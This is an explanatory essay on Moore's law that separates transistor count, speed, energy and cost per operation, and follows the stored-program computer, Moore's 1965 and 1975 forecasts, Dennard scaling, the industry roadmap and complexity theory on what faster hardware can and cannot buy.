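# Moore's law and the classical computer: what sustained hardware progress does and does not imply

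## What Moore's law measures, and what would count as a different kind of computer

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and revised it to two years in 1975. Engineers and their employers produced the doubling, partly because each firm expected its competitors to keep pace; no physical principle requires it. According to *Moore's Law, past and future*, an essay on how far chips can still shrink, the trend roughly held for fifty years.

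Some people conclude from this long run of steady improvement that computers will eventually give way to a new kind of machine. Others extend the curve to predict when machines will become intelligent. Both conclusions depend on what exactly doubles and what a computer does with it.

### Inside the machine

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. In the usual type, current runs along a channel of treated silicon between two contacts, and a metal electrode above the channel, called the gate, turns the current on or off. Two transistors wired in a row pass current only when both are on, while two wired side by side pass it when either is on. An engineer can use a few dozen transistors to build a circuit that adds binary digits, or bits, which are the 0s and 1s that the circuit represents as low and high voltages.

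A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon on which a factory prints transistors and the wires between them. The number of transistors on a chip could grow so fast because they are printed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that a chip takes the same time to make however many components it holds, provided enough of the chips work, whereas in older electronics somebody had to place and attach every part by hand. Fairchild's first silicon integrated circuit, announced in 1961, had four transistors. By 2015, manufacturers could economically put more than 10 billion on one chip, according to the chip-printing specialist Chris Mack in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*.

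Most computers use those transistors to run a stored program. The memory is a row of numbered cells, each holding a number. The processor reads cells, does arithmetic and writes results back. Its instructions are also numbers in the same memory. In a toy machine, the first digit of an instruction might give the operation (1 for load, 2 for add, 3 for store, 0 for stop) and the other two digits a cell. Suppose cell 20 holds 6 and cell 21 holds 7. To add them and store the answer in cell 22, a programmer puts 120, 221, 322 and 000 into cells 00 to 03. Inside the processor, a counter holds the address of the next instruction and a register holds the number being worked on.

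| Instruction | Fetch | Decode | Execute | Store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Copy 120 from cell 00; counter moves to 01 | Load from cell 20 | Read the 6 in cell 20 | Put 6 in the register |
| 221 | Copy 221 from cell 01; counter moves to 02 | Add cell 21 | Read the 7 in cell 21; add it to 6 | Put 13 in the register |
| 322 | Copy 322 from cell 02; counter moves to 03 | Store in cell 22 | Send 13 from the register to memory | Write 13 in cell 22 |
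| 000 | Copy 000 from cell 03 | Stop | Halt | Nothing to store |

A clock, an electrical signal that rises and falls at a fixed rate, keeps the stages in step. One rise and fall is a clock cycle. If each stage takes one cycle, the three working instructions take twelve cycles, or four nanoseconds at three billion cycles a second. To do a different job, the programmer loads different numbers without rewiring the computer.

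Real processors overlap these stages and keep copies of often-used data nearby, but they still follow the same basic scheme, which is named after the mathematician John von Neumann. *Architecture, Simulation and Software Stack to Support Post-CMOS Accelerators* (2025), which describes a European project on unconventional chips, traces the scheme from the early 1950s to the latest processors. It identifies the scheme's lasting weakness as the von Neumann bottleneck, meaning that the processor has to wait at every step for data to arrive. The toy program shows this on a small scale, since only one box in the table contains any arithmetic and most of the rest move numbers.

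A processor's instruction set is the list of codes it executes. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes it as a contract between hardware and software. Programmers rely on 221 meaning "add cell 21", and engineers can change the circuit that does the adding as long as 221 keeps that meaning.

### Four quantities under one name

In his 1965 article, reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), Moore considered how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to minimize the cost of each one. This quantity is narrower than what most versions of his law describe. If a chip has too few components, the cost of its silicon and package is spread over only a few parts, but if it has too many, flaws ruin too large a share of the chips. The cheapest number in 1965 was about 50. Moore estimated that this number had roughly doubled every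 year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. Intel's *Moore’s Law* (2023) still mentions cost, stating that transistors per chip double every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

The meaning of Moore's law changed early. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, finds that by 1975 Moore had moved from chips with the lowest cost per component to the most complex chips. In the 1980s people began describing the law as a doubling of transistors every 18 months, by the early 1990s as a doubling of processor power, and later that decade as a doubling of the computing power available at a fixed price. Mollick (2006) concludes that "Moore's law" is a series of different laws, each replacing the last, and that these replacements made it look accurate. Tuomi goes further and denies that the common versions ever fit the record. Mack does find that the number of components on logic chips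 has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but this finding covers only the count.

For a long time the confusion did little practical harm because of Dennard scaling, a rule named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. When a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink together, it gets faster while power per unit of chip area stays constant. Shrinking transistors therefore improved everything at once, and a single name for all the improvements was good enough. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) nonetheless says it is incorrect to use "Moore's law" for the combination of growing transistor counts, Dennard scaling and better processor design. Four quantities need to be distinguished, each of which can change without the others.

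**Transistors per chip** is a count that a manufacturer can raise just by making the chip bigger. By Moore's own figures, which Tuomi goes through, the most complex chips grew about twentyfold in area between 1959 and 1975. The extra area makes room for more transistors but doesn't make any of them faster or more economical.

**Speed** is the number of operations per second. Extra transistors increase it only if designers find useful work for them. *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (Friedman and Hanbicki, 2021) points out that processor clock speeds levelled off in about 2005, while transistor counts kept rising. It also argues that transistor count is a good measure of performance only for von Neumann machines and closely related designs. Speed could also rise while the count stays the same. *Advancing Computing's Foundation of US Industry & Society* (Conte, Foster and colleagues,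 2021) describes superconducting circuits, which work at very low temperatures and could run at much higher frequencies than today's chips.

**Energy per operation** can be worked out from the power a chip uses for switching, which is proportional to C × V² × f, where C reflects how much charge the circuit has to move, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Dividing by f shows that the energy per cycle is proportional to C × V². Ignoring the current that leaks through transistors when they are off, halving the clock frequency halves the power but leaves the energy per step unchanged. Halving the voltage cuts the energy per step to a quarter with the same number of transistors, though they then switch more slowly. Moore's law doesn't account for energy per operation, which is one of Friedman and Hanbicki's complaints about it.

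**Cost per operation** is the price of the machine plus its electricity, divided by the operations it performs in its lifetime. The price depends partly on the share of manufactured chips that work, which Mack puts at around 20 per cent in the 1970s and 80 to 90 per cent in 2015, a gain of at least four times from the same silicon without any change in the transistor. By his figures, in the decade before 2015 the cost of making a given area of chip rose about 10 per cent a year while the area of a transistor shrank about 25 per cent a year, so the cost of a transistor fell about 17 per cent a year (1.10 × 0.75 ≈ 0.83). If the area had shrunk by less than 9 per cent a year, transistors would have become more expensive even as more of them fitted on a chip. Idle time also raises the cost per operation. A machine that does half the work it could do has twice the purchase price per operation,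 and the European project's paper reports that utilisation in AI training sometimes falls below half.

### Three levels of change

None of these four quantities describes what kind of machine the transistors form. A computer can change in its component (the switch), its organisation (how the parts fit together), or its model of computation (the kind of elementary step it can take).

The move from vacuum tubes to transistors changed the component. A vacuum tube, which controls a current through an evacuated glass bulb, can do a transistor's job but is far larger and hotter. If an engineer built the toy machine out of tubes, the same four instructions would still leave 13 in cell 22. The program would run more slowly, but the programmer would not have to relearn anything.

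Using many processors instead of one changes how a computer is organised. A thousand processors can add a million pairs of numbers in roughly a thousandth of the time one would take, once somebody has written a program that divides the work. If every sum needed the result of the previous one, the extra processors would not help. Each processor still fetches, decodes and executes instructions and stores the results, and one processor with enough memory and time could do the whole job. Moore expected changes of this kind. He wrote in 1965 that computers would be "organized in completely different ways", with memory spread through the machine. A few lines later he wrote that manufacturers would build machines like the existing ones more cheaply and in less time, but he did not say which development would matter more.

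Replacing bits with qubits changes the model of computation. In a classical computer, every state is a definite string of bits, whatever the switches are made of. A qubit, the unit of a quantum computer, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and the machine's elementary steps act on such combinations. The toy instruction set has no such step, and adding transistors would not turn cell 22 into a qubit.

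*Rebooting Neuromorphic Hardware Design* (2020) makes a similar division into physical devices, system architecture and theoretical framework, and adds the task as a fourth part. Conte and colleagues instead rank changes by how much existing technology they would disrupt. Better switches disrupt the least, followed by new internals that can still run today's software, and then by new architectures that need new programs, such as accelerators, which are chips for one family of tasks. The most disruptive group, which they call "non-von Neumann", contains quantum computers, neuromorphic (brain-inspired) computers, and devices that use a physical process to do the computation, as a lens does when it sorts light.

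That ranking suits a government deciding what to fund, which is the paper's subject, but it is less good at distinguishing kinds of machine. It groups brain-inspired chips with quantum computers, even though a brain-inspired chip whose artificial neurons are digital circuits is still a classical computer with its parts in an unusual arrangement.

The word "paradigm" adds to the confusion, because writers apply it at different levels. *Alternative Paradigms of Computation* (2021) uses it for alternative models of computation. The European project's paper uses it for a change in organisation, moving the calculation into the memory. Friedman and Hanbicki follow the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who used the word for the rules and standards that a field agrees on, and they count Moore's law itself as a paradigm that computing should abandon. The inventor Ray Kurzweil calls each new switching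 technology a paradigm. From here on, a computing paradigm means the organisation and model of computation that a generation of machines shares. A new switch alone does not change it, and a machine with a new organisation may still be a classical computer.

### The two inferences

The argument that hardware keeps improving, so a new kind of machine will come, is missing a premise. It starts from a claim about components, or about one of the four quantities above, and concludes something about organisation or the model of computation. The missing premise is that better components bring about change at those other levels. One could argue that cheap transistors let designers afford experiments with new arrangements, or that skills from chip factories carry over to making qubits. One could also appeal to history and claim that whenever one technology reaches its limits, a successor takes its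 place.

*Alternative Paradigms of Computation* argues that the end of Moore's law creates an opening for other kinds of computer, and *Moore's Law, past and future* holds that standard transistor technology has been so successful that it crowded out its alternatives. Tuomi raises the more basic problem that it could be hard to say what a "component" or a "chip" is in a quantum or DNA computer. Anyone who extends the Moore's law curve to such machines would first have to define what is being counted.

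The inference to a date runs: hardware keeps improving, so machine intelligence will come by a given year. Here the reasoning does have a formula. If computing power stands at C₀ in year t₀ and doubles every D years, it reaches a required level N in the year

t₀ + D × log₂(N / C₀).

The forecaster has to decide what C measures. Forecasts of this kind rarely need the quantity Moore described and usually need the computing power that a fixed sum buys, which is the version of the law that Tuomi dates to the 1990s. The doubling also has to continue until the forecast date. The forecaster needs at least a rough value for N, because a requirement a thousand times larger adds about ten doublings, or twenty years if each takes two.

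A forecaster who works from the hardware curve alone must also assume that the algorithms will be ready when the curve reaches N, or that enough computing power will make them easy to find. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) describes moments when exponential growth in hardware makes something feasible, first technically and then economically, such as spreadsheets in the late 1970s, email in the 1980s and machine learning around 2012. Even then, somebody has to write the program. Conte and colleagues attribute the recent successes of AI to both better algorithms and better hardware.

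## 1945 to 1975: the stored-program machine, Moore's forecast and Dennard's scaling rules

John von Neumann described the design of the stored-program computer in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), which he wrote for a machine that the University of Pennsylvania was developing under a US Army contract. The design was already twenty years old in 1965, when Moore plotted the trend that made such computers cheaper.

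### One machine for every program

The university's previous machine, the ENIAC, was an electronic calculator whose operators changed its program by setting switches and plugging in cables, which could take days. Von Neumann's draft divides the new machine into a part that does arithmetic, a part that controls the order of operations, a memory, and parts for input and output. The memory holds both instructions and numbers.

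Von Neumann wanted the machine to be as close to all-purpose as possible, so he separated the instructions for a particular problem from the control circuits that carry out any instructions. In the toy machine, the numbers in cells 00 to 03 change with the problem, while the counter and the decoding circuit stay the same. He also had the machine do one thing at a time, giving up some speed to save equipment. He could do this because vacuum tubes switched much faster than the mechanical relays of earlier machines.

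Von Neumann had joined a project already under way, and some people object to the name "von Neumann architecture" because he did not credit the other contributors. Herman Goldstine, the ENIAC project's security officer, sent out his draft in June 1945, which allowed other groups to build from it. Maurice Wilkes read a copy in 1946 and had a stored-program machine running in Cambridge three years later.

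The stored-program design also had an economic advantage, which mattered more as the market grew. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) points out that computers used to be specialised machines for narrow sets of calculations. Suppose designing a faster processor costs $10 million. If it can only forecast the weather and has 1,000 buyers, each has to contribute $10,000 to the design. If it can also run payrolls and switch telephone calls, because each buyer loads a different program, it might sell a million copies and each buyer's contribution would fall to $10.

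Thompson and Spanuth describe a cycle that follows from this. Chipmakers invest in better chips, more industries start using computers, and their purchases pay for the next improvement. A customer who might have designed a chip for one job has good reason to buy a general-purpose one and wait for faster versions. The general-purpose chip doesn't have to be the best at any particular job for the cycle to continue, as long as it is good enough to sell for many.

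### Moore's cost curve

In 1965, many of the chip industry's customers still wanted to buy separate transistors and design their own circuits. Moore was trying to persuade them to use integrated circuits instead. He later said, in remarks quoted by CIO Dive, that his real objective had been to convey that the technology would "make electronics cheap".

Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) makes the case with a curve of cost per component against the number of components on a chip. The curve falls as more components share the silicon and the package, then rises as flaws ruin more of the chips. A simple model, which is not Moore's own, reproduces the shape. If making and packaging a chip costs A, and a share Y of the chips with N components work, then

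cost per working component = A / (N × Y).

If flaws occur at random, with one for every M components on average, then Y is about e^(−N/M), which makes the cost lowest when N equals M. With A set at $10, the table shows the effect of halving the factory's flaw rate, which raises M from 50 to 100.

| Components per chip | Share that work, M = 50 | Cost per component | Share that work, M = 100 | Cost per component |
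|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | $1.22 | 90% | $1.11 |
| 25 | 61% | $0.66 | 78% | $0.51 |
| 50 | 37% | $0.54 | 61% | $0.33 |
| 100 | 14% | $0.74 | 37% | $0.27 |
| 200 | 2% | $2.73 | 14% | $0.37 |

With fewer flaws, the chip with the lowest cost per component has twice as many components, and each costs half as much. A manufacturer who stayed at 50 components would still save money, but a competitor who moved to 100 would save more. Fewer flaws therefore move the minimum towards bigger chips, and competition leads manufacturers to follow.

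Moore expected the number of components per chip at which cost per component was lowest to rise from 50 in 1965 to about 1,000 in 1970, while that cost fell to a tenth. The 1970 chip would therefore hold twenty times as many components and cost about twice as much (20 × 0.1). In the simple model, which holds A fixed, cost per component would have fallen to a twentieth, but larger circuits cost more to make.

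Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to making every chip work. Packages cost so much more than the silicon inside them that manufacturers had little incentive to reduce flaws, but they could do so when the savings justified the expense. "Only the engineering effort is needed," he wrote. His forecast therefore depended from the start on someone funding that work.

### Five points and a straight line

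Moore based his forecast on little data. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he first drew the line in an internal Fairchild paper, through five points dated from 1959 to 1964. The graph in the published article starts with a single component in 1959 and reaches about 2⁶, or 64, in 1965. EEJournal notes that the graph's vertical axis counts in powers of two, so steady doubling makes a straight line. Moore extended the line by ten years and ten doublings, to 2¹⁶, or 65,536, components in 1975.

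Moore's line gives 2¹¹, or 2,048, components for 1970, about twice the number he expected from the cost curves. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain", and later said he had not expected his forecast of a thousandfold increase to be very accurate.

Besides extending the trend, Moore checked whether 65,000 components would fit. Manufacturers could already place good transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, which gives 500 to the inch and 250,000 to the square inch. At that spacing, 65,000 components take up about a quarter of a square inch, and the silicon discs of the time were at least an inch across. The forecast therefore required manufacturers to pack components closely, without wasting space on wiring, and to produce a large area of silicon with few flaws, but it did not require smaller transistors.

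Moore also asked whether so many components would overheat. He argued that they would not, because a chip is flat and every source of heat is close to a surface that can be cooled. He added that smaller structures could run faster at the same power per unit area. This is the central result of Dennard scaling, and Dennard's group published its derivation nine years later.

Because engineering a large circuit is expensive, Moore suggested either spreading the expense over several identical items or finding quicker ways to design circuits. He acknowledged that building large systems from smaller, separately packaged circuits might be cheaper. The stored-program machine suits the first approach well, since thousands of customers with different problems can buy identical processors. Intel began selling the 4004, a single-chip processor, in 1971.

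### The revision of 1975

Moore returned to the subject in a speech, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). The number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959, or sixteen doublings in sixteen years. This time he broke the growth down by cause.

The twentyfold growth in chip area was one cause. Finer lines had also raised density by a factor of about 32. Lines were about 25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide in the circuits of 1961 and 5 micrometres wide in the 1975 chip, and finer lines make components smaller in both length and width. Together, larger chips and finer lines accounted for a 640-fold increase, which left a factor of about 100. Moore credited that to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning that designers had found ways to fill the chip with working components instead of wiring and the gaps between them.

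Of the sixteen doublings, larger chips contributed 4.3, finer lines 5, and cleverness in layout 6.7. This last contribution was the largest, but it was about to run out. The 1975 chip was a memory that stored bits as packets of charge and passed them from one electrode to the next, so it needed no electrical contacts inside the array and had very little wasted space. Moore thought that further cleverness could add a factor of four at most.

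Moore expected the other two trends to continue. Together they had produced 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. He suggested that the new rate "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade. He was forecasting a slowdown over the next few years, although people often describe the speech as an immediate change in the doubling time from one year to two. The Caltech professor Carver Mead popularised the name "Moore's law" in the same decade.

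The 1975 forecast is better founded than the line through five points because anyone could check its parts separately. It also shows that the steady yearly doubling came from three different processes, one of them temporary. Mollick lists technical innovation as a further cause, separate from clever layout.

### How Dennard scaling works

Smaller components save space, but Moore's breakdown of the growth does not cover how shrinking them affects their speed or heat. Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked that out for transistors in which a thin layer of insulation separates the gate from the channel. Dennard (1981) recalled that his group formed in 1970 to exploit expected advances in printing fine patterns on chips. Others had considered the problem before, and the Computer History Museum's *1974* lists a 1962 report on scaling.

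Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, start with a working transistor and divide its voltages and all its dimensions, including the thickness of the insulation, by the same number k. They also multiply by k the concentration of impurity atoms, which manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts. The gate does not fully control a region near each contact. If the channel got shorter and this region stayed the same size, the gate would start to lose control of the transistor. The lower voltages and extra impurities shrink the region in proportion to the transistor's dimensions.

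The strength of an electric field is voltage divided by distance. Both fall by a factor of k, so the field stays the same and charge moves through the channel at the same speed. The charge under each square micrometre of gate also stays the same, because the thinner insulation raises it by a factor of k and the lower voltage reduces it by the same factor. The current is that charge times its speed times the width of the channel. Only the width changes, so the current falls by a factor of k.

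Capacitance, the C in the power formula given earlier, measures how much charge a part holds per volt. It is proportional to area divided by insulation thickness. The smaller area divides capacitance by k² and the thinner insulation multiplies it by k, so overall it falls by a factor of k. Switching a circuit requires moving a charge of C × V, which takes a time of C × V / I, where I is the current. The table gives the results, with a worked example for k = 1.4.

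| Quantity | How to work it out | Divide by | New value if k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulation thickness | Chosen by the designer | k | 0.71 |
| Voltage | Chosen by the designer | k | 0.71 |
| Area of a transistor | Length × width | k² | 0.51 |
| Current | Charge × speed × width | k | 0.71 |
| Capacitance | Area ÷ insulation thickness | k | 0.71 |
| Switching delay | Capacitance × voltage ÷ current | k | 0.71 |
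| Power per transistor | Voltage × current | k² | 0.51 |
| Energy per switch | Power × delay | k³ | 0.36 |
| Power per unit of area | Power ÷ area | 1 | 1.00 |

Shrinking by a factor of 1.4 is a convenient step because 1.4² is almost 2. Suppose a chip has 10,000 transistors, runs at 5 volts and one million cycles a second, and uses one watt. After one such step, the same area holds about 20,000 transistors. They run at 3.6 volts and 1.4 million cycles a second, and the chip still uses one watt. If all the transistors are as busy as before, the chip performs about 2.7 times as many switching operations for the same electricity.

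This result depends on the lower voltage. If the engineer shrank the transistors and raised the clock rate but kept the voltage at 5 volts, each transistor would use as much power as before. Power is proportional to C × V² × f, and the changes in C and f would cancel. With twice as many transistors in the same area, the chip would use two watts.

Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by building transistors of two sizes, with k set to 5. The larger was typical of commercial transistors of the time, with a channel about 5 micrometres long. The smaller had a 1-micrometre channel and insulation a fifth as thick. When they plotted the smaller transistor's current and voltage on scales reduced by a factor of five, its curves closely matched those of the larger one. They thought the exact match in current was partly luck, because they were unsure of the channel lengths. They also found that charge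 moved about 10 per cent less easily through the silicon with more impurities.

They also reported that the way a transistor turns off would not scale. A transistor that is off still leaks a little current, which falls by a fixed factor for every fixed drop in gate voltage below the level that turns the transistor on. Shrinking the transistor does not make this fall any steeper. Reducing all the voltages therefore leaves a smaller voltage difference between "on" and "off", and the transistor leaks more when it is off. Cooling the chip would steepen the fall, but it would also upset the other scaling relations.

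Shrinking a wire does not make signals travel down it any faster. When its length falls by a factor of k and its cross-section by k², its resistance rises by k and its capacitance falls by k. A signal therefore takes as long to travel down the wire as before, although the transistors at each end switch k times faster. Dennard and colleagues considered these effects minor in the circuits of their day but significant for lines about a micrometre wide. The leakage problem took longer to become serious and helped to end Dennard scaling in the 2000s.

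The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have grown for decades without Dennard's rules, because the chips would eventually have melted. This is right for chips whose transistors all keep switching at full speed. Ten doublings of the count without any saving in power per transistor would raise a chip's power from one watt to about a kilowatt. But "necessary" is too strong for the count alone, which kept rising after clock speeds levelled off in about 2005. The rules made it possible for the count and the speed to rise together.

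### Where the 18 months came from

That combination explains the most common misquotation of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months. Moore insisted that he had not predicted it. The figure is usually credited to David House, a colleague at Intel, who was talking about chip performance. House reasoned that chips were gaining transistors and the transistors were also getting faster, so performance had to double sooner than the transistor count. Retellings date his remark to about 1975. Another explanation is that people split the difference between Moore's one-year and two-year doubling periods.

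House's 18-month doubling of performance amounts to 2.5-fold growth in two years. If the transistor count doubles in that time, speed has to increase by a factor of 1.26. One step of Dennard scaling with k = 1.4 increases it by a factor of 1.4. At one step every two years, performance would grow 2.8-fold in two years and double about every 16 months, provided that designers found useful work for all the extra transistors. So 18 months was a reasonable figure for performance while Dennard scaling lasted. People were mistaken to apply it to the number of transistors, as Tuomi finds they were doing by the 1980s.

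### The same machine, made more cheaply

Moore's and Dennard's calculations do not depend on what a chip computes. The chip behind Moore's 1975 figure was a memory, which does not execute instructions, and Dennard and colleagues also had mainly memory circuits in mind. An engineer can apply a scaling factor of k = 1.4 to a memory, a processor or a washing machine controller and get the same circuit, smaller and faster.

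Moore expected computers to be organised differently, but his calculations don't use that expectation. He assumed that customers would want digital circuits and asked how cheaply a factory could make them. Dennard's group assumed a working transistor and asked how small it could get. Either paper is therefore useful for forecasting the price and speed of a known design, but forecasting a new organisation or model of computation requires other evidence.

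The stored-program machine also had a commercial advantage. Smaller transistors could improve any design, but a new one needed buyers and software written for it, which the stored-program machine already had.

### From forecast to schedule

Moore said at the law's fiftieth anniversary that it had been an economic observation as much as a scientific one. Fortune (2015), which reported his remarks, adds that Intel and others needed considerable engineering effort to make it come true. The companies put much of that effort into keeping pace with one another. In Fortune (2002), Moore explained that Intel copied each new factory process exactly from plant to plant because this brought a new technology into full production sooner, which let Intel "set a faster pace of innovation for our competitors to keep up with".

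Competition was not enough, because no chipmaker can shrink a transistor alone. A chipmaker needs finer printing machines, purer materials and new test equipment, most of which other companies make. Suppliers have to start work years before the chipmaker places an order, and a finer printing machine is of little use until the matching light-sensitive coating is ready. Each company therefore needs to know what the others are aiming for and by when.

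The industry responded by publishing a shared plan. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, started a national roadmap committee in 1992. According to the National Research Council's *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004), hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government worked out what silicon technology would need over the next fifteen years. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* recounts that organisations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1997, and the first international roadmap appeared a year later. The committee revised it in full every two years until 2013.

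Moore had estimated future progress from what engineers had already achieved, whereas the roadmap committees started from the industry's goals and worked back to what each technology had to deliver. To double the number of transistors in a given area, for example, manufacturers have to reduce each dimension to about 0.7 of its previous size. Starting from 500 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), this gives steps of roughly 350, 250, 180 and 130, and the makers of printing machines can plan for each of them. Hamilton, writing in the magazine *Computer*, reports that engineers expected trouble as the features they printed with the 193-nanometre light then in use approached 100 nanometres. The roadmap listed such obstacles as "grand challenges", so researchers knew where to work before a problem stopped production.

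Allan, in *Semiconductor Technology ITRS Roadmap*, says components per chip double every 24 months, though he considers the falling cost per function more important for society. By then the industry was using this figure in its own planning. A new generation of chips arriving on time confirmed Moore's forecast, but it also meant that several hundred companies and laboratories had kept to a timetable. The long record is therefore weaker evidence of an underlying law than it appears, because the people making the chips knew the rate they were expected to meet.

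A shared target alone cannot explain the record, however. If carmakers agreed to double fuel economy every two years, they would soon miss the target however well they coordinated. Chipmakers could meet theirs because a chip has a huge number of nearly identical parts that still work when made smaller, and because Dennard's rules showed how to shrink them without overheating the chip. Sales in a growing market paid for the factories. While those conditions held, a roadmap could help companies coordinate and identify problems early, but it could not reduce transistor leakage or make customers pay for chips that were no longer getting cheaper.

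## 1965 to 1997: faster machines and different machines in complexity theory

Doubling a computer's speed halves the time any program takes. The largest problem the computer can finish in a day doubles in size for some tasks, but grows by only a single item for others. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they need, deals with this difference. The field took its name from *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, the year of Moore's forecast.

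### Steps and problem size

Computer scientists measure running time by counting elementary steps, such as the toy machine's instructions, and finding how the count grows with the input size, n. Finding the largest of n numbers takes about n steps, because the program looks at each number once. Comparing every number with every other takes about n²/2 steps. Testing every setting of n on-off switches takes 2ⁿ tests, since each extra switch doubles the number of settings. Computer scientists usually count steps for the worst input of size n, and they ignore constant factors, so n²/2 and 50n² both count as growth in n².

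The number of steps a method takes is polynomial if it grows like n² or another fixed power of the problem size n, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ or 3ⁿ. In *Paths, Trees, and Flowers* (1965), Jack Edmonds proposed this distinction as the line between good and bad methods while working on a pairing problem. Suppose 100 students have to share double rooms, each will accept only certain roommates, and the college wants to fill as many rooms as possible. If everyone accepted everyone, there would be about 10⁷⁸ ways to pair them off, far too many for a program to check one at a time. Edmonds found a method whose number of steps grows no faster than n⁴, which for 100 students is 100 million. He argued that in practice the difference between polynomial and exponential growth often matters more than the difference between finite and infinite.

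Alan Cobham had picked out the same class of problems in a 1964 talk, but for a different reason. He wanted to say how hard a calculation is without referring to a particular computer. *Favorite Theorems* (2005) quotes his observation that different general classes of machine always seemed to give the same set of functions computable in polynomial time. Theorists now call the class P. According to Cook's *An Overview of Computational Complexity* (1983), von Neumann distinguished polynomial from exponential methods in 1953, and most of the field had treated P as the class of feasible problems since the early 1970s.

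### What a faster machine buys

Michael Garey and David Johnson popularised the distinction with two tables in their textbook *Computers and Intractability* (1979). The University of Victoria's *Understanding Time Complexity* reproduces the tables. One table uses N for the size of the largest problem a computer can solve in an hour, and gives the size of the largest problem a faster computer could solve in the same time.

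The entries follow from simple algebra. A machine s times faster performs s times as many steps in the same time, which raises the largest input size it can handle from N to M. If the task takes nᵏ steps, then Mᵏ = s × Nᵏ, so the speed-up multiplies the limit by the kth root of s. If the task takes 2ⁿ steps, then 2ᴹ = s × 2ᴺ, so the speed-up only adds log₂ s to the limit.

Doubling every two years for forty years gives twenty doublings, a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. The table below adds this millionfold speedup to Garey and Johnson's thousandfold one and gives numerical values for N, assuming the original machine performs a million steps a second.

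| Steps needed | Largest problem in an hour (N) | Machine 1,000 times faster | Machine 2²⁰ times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 3.6 billion | 3.6 trillion (1,000N) | 3,800 trillion (about 1,000,000N) |
| n² | 60,000 | 1.9 million (32N) | 61 million (1,024N) |
| n³ | 1,532 | 15,326 (10N) | 156,000 (102N) |
| n⁵ | 81 | 324 (4N) | 1,304 (16N) |
| 2ⁿ | 31 | 41 (N + 10) | 51 (N + 20) |
| 3ⁿ | 20 | 26 (N + 6) | 32 (N + 13) |

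For a task that takes 2ⁿ steps on n items, each doubling of speed adds exactly one item to what a machine can handle in a given time, however large the problem already is. The textbook chapter *Growth rates* describes a program that handles 1,000 items in an hour and would handle only 1,003 on a machine ten times faster. If hardware speed doubles every two years, the size of problem the machine can handle therefore grows only linearly, by one item every two years.

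In Garey and Johnson's other table, which gives running times, a 2ⁿ task with 60 items takes 366 centuries at a million steps a second. If speed doubled every two years for forty years, the same task would take about 13 days, but a task with 80 items would still take 366 centuries on the faster machine.

A better algorithm can save more time than faster hardware. In the travelling salesman problem, a program has to find the shortest tour through n cities. The obvious method compares up to n! tours (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* recounts that Richard Bellman cut this to about 2ⁿ × n² steps in 1962 by solving smaller tours once and reusing the answers. For 20 cities at a million steps a second, his method reduces the running time from 77,000 years to seven minutes. Hardware alone would have needed more than 32 doublings in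 speed, or about 65 years, to match that gain. But Bellman's method still takes exponential time, and at the same speed it would need more than half a century for 40 cities.

The largest gains come from replacing an exponential method with a polynomial one, as Edmonds did, because the task then moves to a different row of the table. MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?* reports that this was the biggest kind of change found in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), a survey of algorithm families. For large problems, 43 per cent of the families improved at least as fast each year as hardware did under Moore's law. The rest improved more slowly, so nobody can count on a better algorithm to speed up a slow program.

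### Why another classical machine does not help

The table assumes that the new machine takes the same steps as the old one, only faster. A machine built differently might need fewer steps. The answer to whether it would begins with the work of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s.

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with a long tape of cells and a head that sits over one cell. At each step the head reads a symbol, then follows a fixed table of rules to write a symbol and move one cell left or right. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can. Mathematicians cannot prove the thesis because "procedure" is an informal idea, but their attempts to define it all gave the same set of functions. Some problems are outside that set. For example, no Turing machine can decide, for every program, whether that program will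 eventually stop, and a faster processor doesn't change this.

That thesis does not cover running time. The extended version says that a Turing machine can simulate any physical computing device in a number of steps polynomial in the resources the device uses. Shor, in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, calls it the quantitative Church's thesis. Other writers restrict it to "reasonable" machines. Shor replies that it is hard to see what "reasonable" could mean here except that somebody could build the machine and it would work.

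The stored-program computer fits the extended thesis. It can reach any memory cell in one step, whereas a Turing machine has to move its head there one cell at a time. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Turing machine can simulate an idealised stored-program machine in at most about the cube of the time that machine takes. Cubing keeps polynomial time polynomial (n² becomes n⁶) and exponential time exponential (2ⁿ becomes 8ⁿ). Cook puts the usual slowdown between computer models lower, at no more than the square of the original time.

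Suppose an inventor announces a classical machine that solves a problem in n² steps when the best known method takes 2ⁿ. If the extended thesis is right, an ordinary computer can simulate the machine with only a polynomial slowdown, so the inventor has found a polynomial-time algorithm that existing computers can run.

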